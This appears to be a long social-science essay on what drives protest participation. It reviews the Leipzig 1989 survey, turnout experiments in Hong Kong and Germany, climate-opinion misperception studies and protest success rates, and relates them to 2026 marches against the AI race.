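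Turnout alone is not enough to tell whether Kuran or Lohmann is right, since both predict that it will grow. Weekly measurements of private opinion would be better evidence. If Kuran is right, most marchers already despised the regime in August, while Lohmann's theory implies that many came to think worse of it as they watched others march. Reliable answers would have been hard to collect because people feared the secret police. Both processes could also have occurred together, with some people learning something new from the crowd and others merely feeling safer in it.

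### Asking Leipzig a year later

*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports the best-known attempt to find out why people marched. In November and December 1990 the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents and separately interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. Respondents wrote down whether they had taken part in the protests and sealed their answers in an envelope so the interviewer could not see them. Of the 1,225 residents who gave a valid answer, 320 (26 per cent) said they had marched on 9 October. Across the city, that share would equal about 115,000 residents aged 15 or over, a result that eventually led Opp to doubt the figure of 70,000.

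Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, used the survey to test a broad set of motives. The only one with a major effect was political discontent weighted by how much political influence a person believed she had. This is very close to qB in the decision rule, which is the worth of success multiplied by the chance of being decisive, both as the person saw them. The finding does not support the idea that moral duty separated marchers from everyone else.

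Expecting repression made no difference to who marched, which is surprising given the blood supplies and the rumours. Threats may have frightened some people and angered others, leaving little overall effect. Friends mattered a great deal because the motives to take part were concentrated in their circles. Opposition groups could do little to create such motives, and they hardly needed to organise anyone, because discontented people already knew that others like them would be near the church after Monday prayers.

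The Leipzig demonstrations provide some of the strongest evidence that people stay out of protests because they think action is futile. People who believed they could make a difference were more likely to march. But one person among more than 100,000 can hardly have determined what the police did, and Opp, Voss and Gern argue that people overestimated their own influence. If so, many of them marched because of a mistaken belief.

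In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), a review of their book, Lohmann objects that the survey cannot show that anyone was mistaken. She imagines ten people, any three of whom can overthrow the government. Each person gains 1 if the government falls and loses a private amount between 0 and 1 by taking part, with every amount equally likely. A person joins if her loss would be smaller than her chance of being decisive, meaning the chance that exactly two of the other nine join. Even though everyone judges this chance correctly, the group can settle into three patterns of participation.

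| Chance that any one person joins | Her chance of being decisive | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 28% | 28% | 57% |

In the first pattern, nobody expects anyone else to come, so one person's arrival would achieve nothing and everyone is right to stay at home. In the last pattern, each person expects each of the others to join with a probability of 28 per cent. The chance that exactly two others join is also 28 per cent, so the 28 per cent of people whose cost is below 0.28 join. The same ten people have either no chance of success or a better than even chance, depending only on what they expect of each other. This is another version of the assurance problem.

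A ten-person model supports the claim in principle but does not explain Leipzig. Lohmann acknowledges that crowds of hundreds of thousands challenge theories of this kind, because each person's chance of being decisive becomes tiny. In his reply to her review, Opp maintains that the protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime, and that surveys are better evidence of what they believed than a model built on unrealistic assumptions.

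Lohmann's other criticism is more damaging to the survey. Respondents described their expectations a year later, when they knew that the protests had succeeded beyond their hopes. She doubts that they would have given the same answers after a defeat. The researchers did check for false answers about what people had done. For example, the share who admitted having belonged to the ruling party matched the party's own records. But these checks did not cover what people had expected.

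Hindsight alone could produce a link between perceived influence and marching if it affected marchers' answers differently from non-marchers'. Marchers had a particular reason to remember feeling influential, since they had taken part in something that worked. People who stayed at home could excuse themselves by saying that one more person would have made no difference. If hindsight had raised everyone's answers equally, it would not matter much, because the difference between the two groups would stay the same.

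Some marchers do not remember weighing the decision to join. Schindelbeck quotes a 16-year-old schoolboy who watched the crowd pass, afraid but wanting to join, and said his brain seemed to have switched off. Then he was in the crowd and felt strong. Schindelbeck, who draws on an old school of crowd psychology that is now out of favor, takes such accounts as evidence that feeling came first. These accounts were also recalled after the protests had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped them. Still, if the boy felt strong because he had joined, that confidence cannot have been his reason for joining.

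### Those who came first

The survey's main results concern the demonstrations as a whole, and most participants came after the crowds had become large. The people in the churchyard in September came earlier. By 18 September they knew about the 120 arrests, and the state had put down every serious challenge for 36 years. They had no good reason to think they would bring down the government, or even that a large crowd would join them. Expected success therefore cannot explain how the demonstrations began.

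Some of the early marchers may have been more hopeful than their neighbours. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too"), a computer simulation of how attitudes spread, found that critics of a regime gradually come to think change more likely than less discontented people do. The early marchers may also have had smaller aims, such as freedom to travel, which a modest crowd might have been enough to achieve. But for many of them, marching was probably worth the risk whatever came of it, especially as they met every week among people who felt the same. The claim that people wait for signs of success fits far better with the tens of thousands who came in October, when there were already marchers to follow.

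### Protests that did not spread

Leipzig is famous because its cascade happened. The obvious failure to compare it with is the East German rising of June 1953, which Lohmann estimates involved 500,000 people. The protesters of 1953 had overcome the problem of getting enough people to join at least as well as those of 1989, but a large turnout was not enough in itself. The authorities in 1953 were willing to use force, and Soviet troops helped to crush the rising, whereas in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

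Far more protests fail because they never grow. In the autumn of 1983 a small group gathered with candles in Leipzig's market square, and on another evening about a hundred young people stood there in a circle. Schindelbeck quotes the pastor Friedrich Magirius, who recalls that the police drove them away at once and arrested some of them. The Museum in der Runden Ecke lists further protests in the city between January and July 1989, over democratic rights, travel, the rigged elections, pollution and the freedom of artists. None of them led to growing weekly marches, though each may have made the next one a little easier.

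A person deciding whether to go to the churchyard in September could judge only from this record, which was mostly of failure. Histories of the revolution focus on the one run of protests that grew, so they make joining early look more promising than it was. The two dozen people who stood outside OpenAI in October 2026 were fewer than the crowd at St Nicholas on 4 September or the young people with candles in 1983. We cannot tell from their number alone which of those two protests theirs will resemble.

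## Experiments on expected turnout in Hong Kong and Germany

A year after the protests had succeeded, the Leipzig survey asked people what they had expected beforehand. An experiment can avoid this hindsight problem by asking people before a protest how many others they think will come. Researchers then give a randomly chosen group of them new information about turnout, and afterwards find out who went. Hearing that turnout will be higher than they thought should make people more likely to go if they face an assurance problem, and less likely if they are free riders. Economists call people's decisions strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second.

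### The Hong Kong march of 1 July 2016

Hong Kong's democracy movement used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China in 1997. About half a million people marched in 2003, and the government then withdrew a security bill that many residents feared. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied the 2016 march, which targeted the city's chief executive and came shortly before an election.

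A week before the march, the researchers emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Those who replied said whether they planned to march and guessed what percentage of the other participants planned to. They earned a small bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth. About 17 per cent planned to march. The average guess was 16 per cent, but individual guesses varied widely.

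The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure and asked everyone how many of the others would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. 1,234 students from Hong Kong completed all three surveys.

Some students had guessed less than 17 per cent and others more, so the researchers analysed these groups separately. The numbers of marchers in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

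| Student's guess | Effect of the information on expected turnout | Marched without the information | Marched with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the other students planned to go than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Across both groups, each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. In an assurance problem, higher expected turnout would instead make students more likely to march.

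The result depends on 37 marchers. The fall of 2.1 points among students who had guessed too low is weak evidence on its own. The rise of 6.4 points among those who had guessed too high is statistically much stronger, but it relies on a comparison group in which 28 students had planned to march and only one did. If four more of them had marched, the estimated rise would have been 2.8 points.

Attendance was also self-reported. The researchers had checked whether students would admit to sensitive opinions, and found that they were open about supporting independence for Hong Kong but tended to hide support for violence. Students probably found it easy to admit that they had been on a legal and peaceful march. Those who wanted to please the researchers would have been more likely to claim they had marched after hearing that marching was popular, which would have pushed the result the other way.

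A larger experiment supports the finding. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, recruited 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities two weeks before a climate protest and gave a randomly chosen subset information about turnout. Each additional percentage point of expected participation by others in the study lowered a person's chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points on average. The effect was similar in size to the one in Hong Kong, although the cause, country and age group were different.

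### Why news of a bigger march kept students away

Free riding is the obvious explanation, but it works only if the students already expected the crowd to be roughly large enough to succeed. If they had expected it to fall far short, hearing that more people would march would have made their own presence more useful. The students did expect a big crowd. Their average guess for the whole city was about 155,000 people, but only 26,000 came.

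Among students who had similar political views and expected a similar turnout, the more altruistic were more likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues take this as a sign that students saw marching as a contribution to a shared benefit.

But a strict calculation of one's own effect could hardly have produced this result. Among students who had guessed too low, the information raised the expected size of the march by about 13,000. One person's chance of being decisive is negligible whether the crowd is 130,000 or 143,000. If free riding explains the result, the students must have been acting on a looser sense of whether they were needed. The researchers did not ask them how much difference they expected to make.

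Danger is another possible explanation. Many theories of protest assume that a large crowd is safer because the police cannot arrest everyone, but the Hong Kong students thought a crackdown was more likely at a larger march. Suppose the police have a 5 per cent chance of attacking a small march and a 40 per cent chance of attacking a large one, and an attack would injure 10 per cent of the small crowd or 2 per cent of the large one. Each marcher's risk of injury is then 0.5 per cent at the small march and 0.8 per cent at the large one. If the police were certain to attack either march, the risk would be 10 per cent at the small one and 2 per cent at the large one. A larger crowd can therefore be more dangerous if the government tolerates small protests, but safer if it tolerates none.

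Some students may also have marched to show what kind of person they were. Joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment than joining a huge one. The marchers who had learned that turnout would be lower than they thought had friends who were more opposed to the government than other marchers' friends were. They may have gone partly to impress those friends. When the researchers asked 59 people who joined the 2017 march for their reasons, 28 said they believed it would produce political change and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity.

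### Rival rallies in Berlin and Erfurt

People on opposite sides of a dispute can react to news about expected turnout in opposite ways. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) studied two rallies by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the left-wing counter-protests against them. In Berlin in May 2018, about 5,000 people joined the AfD's rally and 25,000 opposed it. In Erfurt a year later, the numbers were about 1,000 and 4,000.

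The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters from both sides. The sample was unusually active, having attended an average of five earlier protests each. Of these people, 34 per cent were certain they would attend one of the upcoming protests, and another 30 per cent had not decided. The researchers had obtained a low and a high forecast of each side's turnout from people familiar with the organisers, and they showed each participant one of the two, chosen at random, for each side. The forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000 in Berlin, and 1,000 and 3,000 in Erfurt.

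AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own rally were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go than those who saw the low one. Counter-protesters who saw the high forecast for their own side were 5.8 points more likely to say they would go. The forecast for the opposing side had no clear effect on either group.

These figures measure intentions. To measure attendance, the researchers asked people to send in a photograph of themselves at the protest, but only a few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The photographs show an effect in the same direction as the intentions, though it is statistically significant only for the left. In Hong Kong, 17 per cent of the students planned to march and 3 per cent went, so an effect on intentions may be much larger than the effect on turnout.

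Hager and colleagues suggest that the counter-protesters had more social reasons to go. They knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to describe protests as fun. Berlin's nightclubs had organised a procession with electronic music, and the Erfurt counter-protest included a free pop concert, while the AfD's rallies offered speeches. A larger crowd usually makes a party more enjoyable, but few people would attend a political speech to enjoy the crowd.

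The counter-protesters could also expect more approval. In a representative survey, 43 per cent of Germans said they would praise the people who protested against the AfD in Berlin, but only 20 per cent would praise the AfD's marchers and 54 per cent would scorn them. A larger rally attracts more attention, which appeals to people who expect praise. These explanations are tentative, because the researchers had not planned to test them and had only two pairs of rallies to compare. But they fit another result, that the high forecast put off AfD supporters with little experience of protest far more than experienced ones, who presumably had more friends in the crowd.

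### Students paid to count a crowd

Friends mattered in another experiment at the same Hong Kong university. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether going to one march makes a person more likely to go to the next. People who march twice may simply care more about the cause, so the researchers needed to choose at random which students to send to a march.

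In 2017 the researchers offered a random part of the students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the 1 July march, which would take about five minutes once a student was there. To check whether the money itself changed behaviour, they offered other students the same sum to report on crowding in metro stations a week later. Students with the metro offer marched about as rarely as those with no offer, so the money itself made no visible difference. The researchers also grouped the students by subject and year, and varied the share of each group who received the march offer from none to three-quarters. They had complete answers from 849 students.

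The offer of payment raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 1 per cent. In 2018, when nobody was paying, students who had received the offer were still about 5 percentage points more likely to march than the others.

This lasting effect depended on how many classmates had also received the offer. Where three-quarters of a group had received it, those students were about 8 percentage points more likely to march in 2018 than the others in their group. Where half had received it, the difference was about 3 points. A student who was the only recipient in a group appeared less likely to march the next year, though that may be chance. Students without the offer were not noticeably more likely to march when their classmates had received it. Going to the same march as classmates seems to have brought people back, rather than merely knowing people who had gone.

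The students who had gone together may have kept marching because they made friends, who make a march more enjoyable and easier to arrange. In the groups where at least half had received the offer, those students more often reported new or closer friendships with politically active people. But the researchers asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some of the friendships may have resulted from it. The increase in friendships was also slightly larger in the groups where half had received the offer than in those where three-quarters had, even though the three-quarters groups had the highest attendance, with over 40 per cent of the paid students who planned to march in 2018 doing so.

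Noam Yuchtman, who worked on both Hong Kong studies, told the American Economic Association that organisers who want people to stay committed for the long run should work "through social groups".

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments agree on little except that people respond to what they hear about others.

| Protest | What changed | Effect on a person's own participation |
|---|---|---|
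| Hong Kong march, 2016 | Expected turnout among fellow students | Higher expectations lowered attendance |
| German climate protest | Expected turnout among others in the study | Higher expectations lowered participation |
| AfD rallies, 2018 and 2019 | Forecast for the person's own side | The high forecast lowered intentions |
| Protests against the AfD, 2018 and 2019 | Forecast for the person's own side | The high forecast raised intentions |
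| Hong Kong march, 2018 | Having gone the year before alongside classmates | Attendance rose |

Political leaning alone cannot explain this. Climate protesters in German cities probably lean left, yet they reacted to higher expected turnout the same way AfD supporters did.

Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile the two Hong Kong studies by distinguishing friends from strangers. News that more strangers are coming can make a person feel less needed, or more afraid of the police. If her friends are going, the day is more pleasant, she has people to travel with, and they may notice if she stays at home. The counter-protesters in Berlin and Erfurt reacted to a forecast about strangers, but many were going to what was partly a street party, where strangers add to the fun too. A large crowd therefore gives people a reason to stay at home if they march mainly to win, and a reason to go if they march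 to be with others.

Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to be most common in long-running movements that can win small concessions under a government that allows some protest. Someone who misses one annual march can go to the next. They expect the opposite result where a single protest will either topple a regime or end in defeat, and where the police will attack however many people march. They name eastern Europe before 1989 as a place where larger protests would have seemed safer. That would help explain the growing crowds in Leipzig, though the survey there found that expecting repression did not affect who marched.

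Studies that look beyond a single march often find that protest spreads. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) report that social media in China made waves of protest across many cities far more likely, even though it carried hardly any material to help people organise. *Protest without Romance*, a dissertation from the University of Bayreuth, finds that participation spreads through social networks in the United States. Such studies cannot easily separate the effect of expecting a large turnout from the effects of other things people learn at the same time, such as where to meet or how angry others are. A person may join because a protest in the next city reminded her of her own complaint, without expecting a larger turnout.

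Marches against the AI race are legal, peaceful and repeated, like the Hong Kong marches of those years, so a high forecast may not bring more people out. These experiments give more support to the suggestion that employees of AI companies attend in groups of ten colleagues than to a public count of strangers' pledges. However, the Hong Kong students already expected a large march, and the information changed that expectation only modestly. Someone who expects 300 people and then learns that 100,000 will come has a far bigger change in expectation, and could well become more likely to attend.

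### Turnout and the chance of success

All the experiments that gave people information changed their beliefs about turnout. None was designed to change people's beliefs about what a given turnout could achieve, which is the other doubt covered by "if they thought it would work".

The Hong Kong students thought that a larger march had a better chance of winning democratic institutions. Hearing that more people were coming should therefore have made them slightly more hopeful, but it made them less likely to go. This counts against the simplest form of the claim, that any rise in the perceived chance of success makes people more likely to take part. However, the researchers did not ask about success again after giving the information, and the change in hope may have been tiny. A student who was sure that Beijing would ignore any march had no reason to become more hopeful.

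To test that doubt, researchers would have to give people evidence about what protests achieve without changing how many people they expect to turn out. In Hong Kong, they could have reminded some students that the government withdrew its security bill after the 2003 march, and others that the 2014 march, which also drew hundreds of thousands, did not win citizens the right to nominate candidates for chief executive. They would then need to ask all the students both how many people they expected to turn out and what they thought the protesters could achieve, because a reminder of a past success might also make students expect a bigger crowd.

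## Climate change surveys: what people believe about each other

The Hong Kong and German experiments changed people's expectations of turnout at a particular march. Climate researchers have asked more broadly whether people know how many others share their views. Someone who wrongly believes that hardly anyone agrees with her has reason to expect a small crowd. If this mistake keeps people at home, telling them the true figure would be an easy remedy, and several teams have tried it.

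### How far people underestimate one another

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to guess what percentage of the country worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies to address it. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same survey company and policy descriptions. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported each policy, but the average guesses ranged from 37 to 43 per cent. Most people mistook a majority of about two to one for a minority. Even Democrats guessed below half on average, and people were no better at judging their own state than the whole country.

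Even with the same wording in both surveys, comparing actual support with people's guesses about it can mislead. The description of the Green New Deal, a plan for rapid investment in clean energy, promised jobs and a stronger economy but didn't mention the cost. Sparkman and colleagues argue that if such wording inflates support, it should inflate the guesses too. That is true only if people guess how others would answer that question. If they instead guess how others would vote on a real bill, their low guesses may be less mistaken than they look.

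The organisers of the march on Washington hope that a huge crowd would show worried people how many others agree with them. The American survey only slightly supports this. In the states with the most climate protests per head, people underestimated national opinion by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 28 points in the states with the fewest. But Sparkman and colleagues counted any protest of at least 100 people, and a march of 100,000 might have a larger effect.

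People in many countries make this mistake. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found something similar among 8,000 adults in the United States. The same four economists then asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. According to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, an interview with the economists, 69 per cent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country.

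People who thought more of the others would pay were also more willing to pay themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point rise in their own probability of being willing. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the share of the world's population willing to contribute by about 12 percentage points. But the causation could run the other way, since people who would pay may assume that others are like themselves, and in that case correcting their guesses would not make more people willing to pay.

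Politicians also underestimate public support for some climate policies. A minister who thinks voters would punish her for acting may hold back even if most of them want her to act. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues received answers from 1,599 German politicians' offices, from town councils up to the federal parliament (*Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*). The politicians, or in some cases perhaps their staff, correctly judged how far the public would accept information campaigns but greatly underestimated its acceptance of climate taxes and laws. A protest that showed politicians how much support there is might therefore achieve something even if it changed no voter's mind.

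The size of the politicians' error depends on which survey of the public is used for comparison. Their guesses of the share of Germans willing to give 1 per cent of their income were 29 points lower than the result of an online survey, and 56 points lower than the German result of the 125-country survey, which used telephone interviews. Both samples were meant to be representative, yet their results differed by about 27 points. People may find it harder to refuse a person on the telephone than a web page, and some may have changed their minds between the two surveys. Whatever the reason, the true share is less certain than either comparison suggests.

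### What happened when researchers corrected the mistake

In the most encouraging experiment, Andre and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and carried out a few of their choices, selected at random. Before choosing, one group learned that 62 per cent of Americans try to fight global warming, another learned that 79 per cent think people should try, and a control group learned neither.

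Telling people the figure for what others do raised donations by $12, or 4.7 per cent, and telling them the figure for what others approve of raised donations by $16, or 6.3 per cent. Both figures also raised support for climate policies. The effects were largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. The information closed about a quarter of the gap in donations between people who doubted that humans cause climate change and people who accepted that they do.

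These gains are real but small, and giving was easy because participants had not earned the money and would probably never receive it. Judging by the percentages, people in the control group already gave away about $255 of the $450. People who had guessed too high gave no less after they learned the lower true figure. If people simply matched their giving to what they believed about others, those donations should have fallen. The researchers could not measure this group's response precisely, but it suggests that the message may have worked partly by reminding people that others approve of giving.

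In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tried to correct people's beliefs about each other in 11 countries, from Brazil to Japan. They used real polling figures to tell people who believed in climate change what share of their compatriots believed in it too. Some earlier studies had used invented figures, which can overstate that share. The information increased people's willingness to state their opinion by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the true effect may be zero. It did not make them more willing to change how they lived or more supportive of government action.

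Geiger and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 219 Brazilians to check whether people had ignored the message. The message raised participants' estimates of how many others believed in climate change by about 11 points. So people probably took in the correction, and it made almost no difference to what they were prepared to do.

The researchers also asked whether the country's citizens could jointly prevent the harm of climate change, a measure of perceived group efficacy. Learning that more people shared their view did not raise participants' ratings. The average rating was above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 with or without this information, so most people already thought joint action could work, and doubt about it was not their main obstacle.

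The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action* describes a German study with much the same result. Accurate information corrected people's beliefs about public opinion but did not meaningfully change their own views or intentions.

All these studies except the $450 one relied on what people said they would do. The psychologist Kevin Tiede and his colleagues also measured what people did, in five experiments with about 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, describes how the researchers first asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then offered them the chance to do it. Thirty-seven per cent said they would give, and 4 per cent gave.

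Participants guessed that 34 per cent of the others would say yes, which was nearly right, but their guess that 23 per cent would actually give was unexpectedly high, at almost six times the true figure. In another experiment, people could join a Greenpeace-led constitutional complaint against the German government or donate to support it. According to *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the research paper, people overestimated both how many others would take political action and how many would donate.

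In the last two experiments, the researchers told some people that 68 per cent were willing to give and others that 4 per cent had given. The high figure made people say they were more willing to donate, but neither figure visibly changed how many did. Tiede cautions that more people might have given with more time and a choice of charity. With so few donors, only a large effect would have been noticeable. Even so, the remedy failed in the closest test of it on action that costs people their own money.

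A sit-in resembles the WWF donation more than the division of $450, because a protester gives up her own day and may get a criminal record. Unlike both, it is public. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford University researcher who was not involved in the study, told Milligan that visible behaviour such as protesting might influence other people more than private donations do. She also suggested that people may need to experience wide support rather than read a percentage once. If she is right, these experiments underestimate the effect a visible crowd could have, though the Hong Kong students' reaction to news of a bigger march is a reason for caution.

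### Does a wrong guess show a wrong belief?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, Geiger recalls a conference she attended as a doctoral student, where a speaker asked the audience what percentage of people doubted climate change. Some said 30 percent and others 50, but the answer was about 5. The audience may have been too pessimistic about the public, or people may simply be bad at percentages and overestimate anything rare.

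People also misjudge proportions on subjects other than climate. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, discuss how Americans greatly overestimate the numbers of Muslims, Jews and other minorities in their country. A person who is unsure of a figure does well to move her guess towards a middling value, which protects her from very large errors. She then overestimates small groups and underestimates large ones, whatever she feels about them. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede says that such general habits could produce part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance.

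To check how much of the evidence this explains, suppose everyone has the right figure roughly in mind but, being unsure, answers halfway between it and 50. The last column of the table shows what the average guess would then be.

| What people guessed | True figure | Average guess | Halfway between the truth and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% | 65% |
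| Americans who support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 59% |
| People in 125 countries who would give 1% of income | 69% | 43% | 60% |
| Americans who think people should try to fight global warming | 79% | 61% | 65% |
| Brazilians who think humans at least partly cause climate change | 88% | 67% | 69% |
| Participants who gave 1% of income to WWF | 4% | 23% | 27% |

The halfway rule is close to the average guesses in the last three rows, so those errors may not reflect pessimism about other people. It is far off in the first three. A pull towards 50 can lower a guess from 80 to 50 but no further, and even people who chose numbers at random would average about 50. Guesses of 37 and 43 per cent about a large majority therefore need some other explanation.

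Someone who favours the general explanation can answer that the middling value need not be 50, since guesses in the American policy survey clustered around 25 per cent as well as 50. If people give the truth a weight of one-third and a starting point of 32.5 per cent a weight of two-thirds, this reproduces both average guesses in Tiede's first experiment, 34 per cent for the share who said they would give and 23 per cent for the share who gave, though any two figures would fit some rule of this kind. The same weights predict an average guess of about 45 per cent in the 125 countries, close to the 43 per cent that people gave. But they predict 48 per cent for the share of Americans who think people should try to fight global warming, and the average guess was 61.

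No single starting point fits all the rows. People seem to start from a lower estimate of others' support when the question concerns paying money or accepting a policy than when it concerns an opinion that requires nothing. This looks like a real belief that others will agree with a cause but be reluctant to pay for it or accept policies that serve it. The behavior of Tiede's donors suggests that this belief is correct, and that people may even expect too much of each other.

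A sympathiser who stays at home may therefore underestimate how many people share her view and overestimate how many will act on it. The Hong Kong students, for example, expected a far bigger march than the one that took place. Correcting both errors would make her feel less alone in her opinion, but she would also expect fewer people to join her at a protest.

### Efficacy, anger and identity

Psychologists have mostly studied the other doubt, about whether action would work, by asking people how effective they think protest is and whether they would take part. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined the results of many such studies in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*. On average, willingness to act had a correlation of 0.34 with perceived efficacy, 0.35 with a sense of injustice and 0.38 with identity, meaning how strongly people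 feel they belong to the group. (A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one, rising and falling together.) Anger about an injustice predicted action better than an unemotional judgement that something was unfair.

A later and larger review by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) added moral conviction, the sense that something is right or wrong in principle. All four motives were associated with more collective action. The reviews therefore partly support the claim that people stay out when success seems unlikely, because people who think protest works are more willing to protest. But that belief is one of several motives of similar strength, so a campaigner could do as well by making people angrier or giving them a group to belong to.

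Suppose half of a group of 200 people think protest works, and half of the 200 intend to join a march. A correlation of 0.34 between the two would mean that about 67 of the 100 people who think protest works intend to march, as do about 33 of the 100 who doubt it.

Many of the studies measured intentions instead of attendance, and intentions predict attendance poorly. If only one in six of the people in the example who planned to march did so, roughly the proportion among the Hong Kong students, about 11 hopeful people and 5 or 6 doubtful ones would march. The hopeful would still be twice as likely to march, but the correlation between hope and marching would fall to about 0.10 because nearly everybody in both groups would stay home. It would fall further if hopeful people were also less likely than doubtful ones to follow through on their plans.

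Asking about beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire can also distort the answers. People who have just said that protest works may feel they ought to say they would join one, and people who have already decided to go may overstate its chances to justify their decision. Some of the studies in the 2008 review were experiments that raised or lowered perceived efficacy, and they suggest that it does have some influence of its own. But they don't show that people who say they would protest would actually risk a night in jail.

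### Radical action without hope

The strongest evidence against the claim concerns people who do take drastic action. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Nicole Tausch and colleagues distinguished ordinary protest, such as demonstrating, from action that breaks the rules of wider society, including violence. They surveyed 332 people about student protests in Germany, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy.

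People who thought that their group could be effective were more willing to take part in ordinary protest, as the reviews would lead us to expect. Those who thought that it could achieve little were more inclined to radical action. Anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest, and contempt for the other side with radical action. Tausch and colleagues suggest that angry people still hope to change their opponents' behaviour, while contemptuous people have given up that hope. People who see no prospect of winning by accepted means may also feel that they have nothing to lose.

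If this pattern held for AI, the people most ready to break the law would include some of the least hopeful, and raising everybody's hopes would bring more people to marches before it brought more people to block doorways. It might even draw a few desperate people back from violence. But the studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so they cannot show that losing hope made anyone radical. They also measured support or willingness more than action. A peaceful sit-in falls somewhere between the two kinds of protest. It breaks the law, but the people who held one at Anthropic liked the staff, so they are not good examples of protesters who feel contempt.

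### What Americans think about superintelligence

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. An advocacy group chose the questions, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. The poll also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the resignations of 2026, so opinion may have hardened since.

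Taken at face value, 64 per cent is about 170 million adults. By May 2026, roughly one in 160,000 of them had signed the pledge to march on Washington. Most had presumably never heard of it, and the climate experiments show that agreeing with a pollster commits people to very little. Most Americans also supported the nuclear freeze, but few took part in sit-down protests for it.

No published survey seems to have asked people how many others they think want to slow AI down. The question would be easy to add to the next poll. If the true figure were still 64 per cent and the average guess was about 57, people's tendency to guess closer to 50 when unsure could explain the error. An average guess of 40 would point to pluralistic ignorance, with people mistaking a majority view for a minority one. The pollsters should also ask respondents whether they would give up a day's pay to sit outside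 an AI company, then invite the same respondents to do so on a named date and count who comes.

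## How often protest succeeds, and whether a small chance excuses staying at home

Someone who stays away from a protest because she expects it to fail may be right about its chances. Whether that justifies staying at home is a separate, ethical question. The answer depends partly on how small the chance of success is and on what counts as success, so this section considers the forecast first.

### Success rates since 1900

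The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that nonviolent ones were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Chenoweth extended the count to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Of the nonviolent campaigns that had ended by then, about 51 per cent succeeded outright, 16 per cent had limited success and 33 per cent failed. About 26 per cent of the violent campaigns succeeded. A campaign counts as a success if it brought down a government or won a territory's independence within a year of the campaign's peak.

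These numbers show that protest sometimes works, but the 51 per cent figure doesn't give the odds for a sit-in outside Anthropic, because it covers only campaigns to remove a national leadership or win independence. Chenoweth mentions thousands of other campaigns, including ones for corporate accountability, that the statistics leave out because fewer figures exist for them. The original data also exclude any campaign that never drew 1,000 people, and no march against the AI race in San Francisco had drawn that many by November 2026.

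Historians probably overlook many failures. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that a failed armed revolt leaves casualties and headlines, while a failed peaceful campaign may leave no trace outside its own country. If researchers recorded 100 peaceful campaigns, of which 51 succeeded, and missed another 50 that failed, the true success rate would be 34 per cent.

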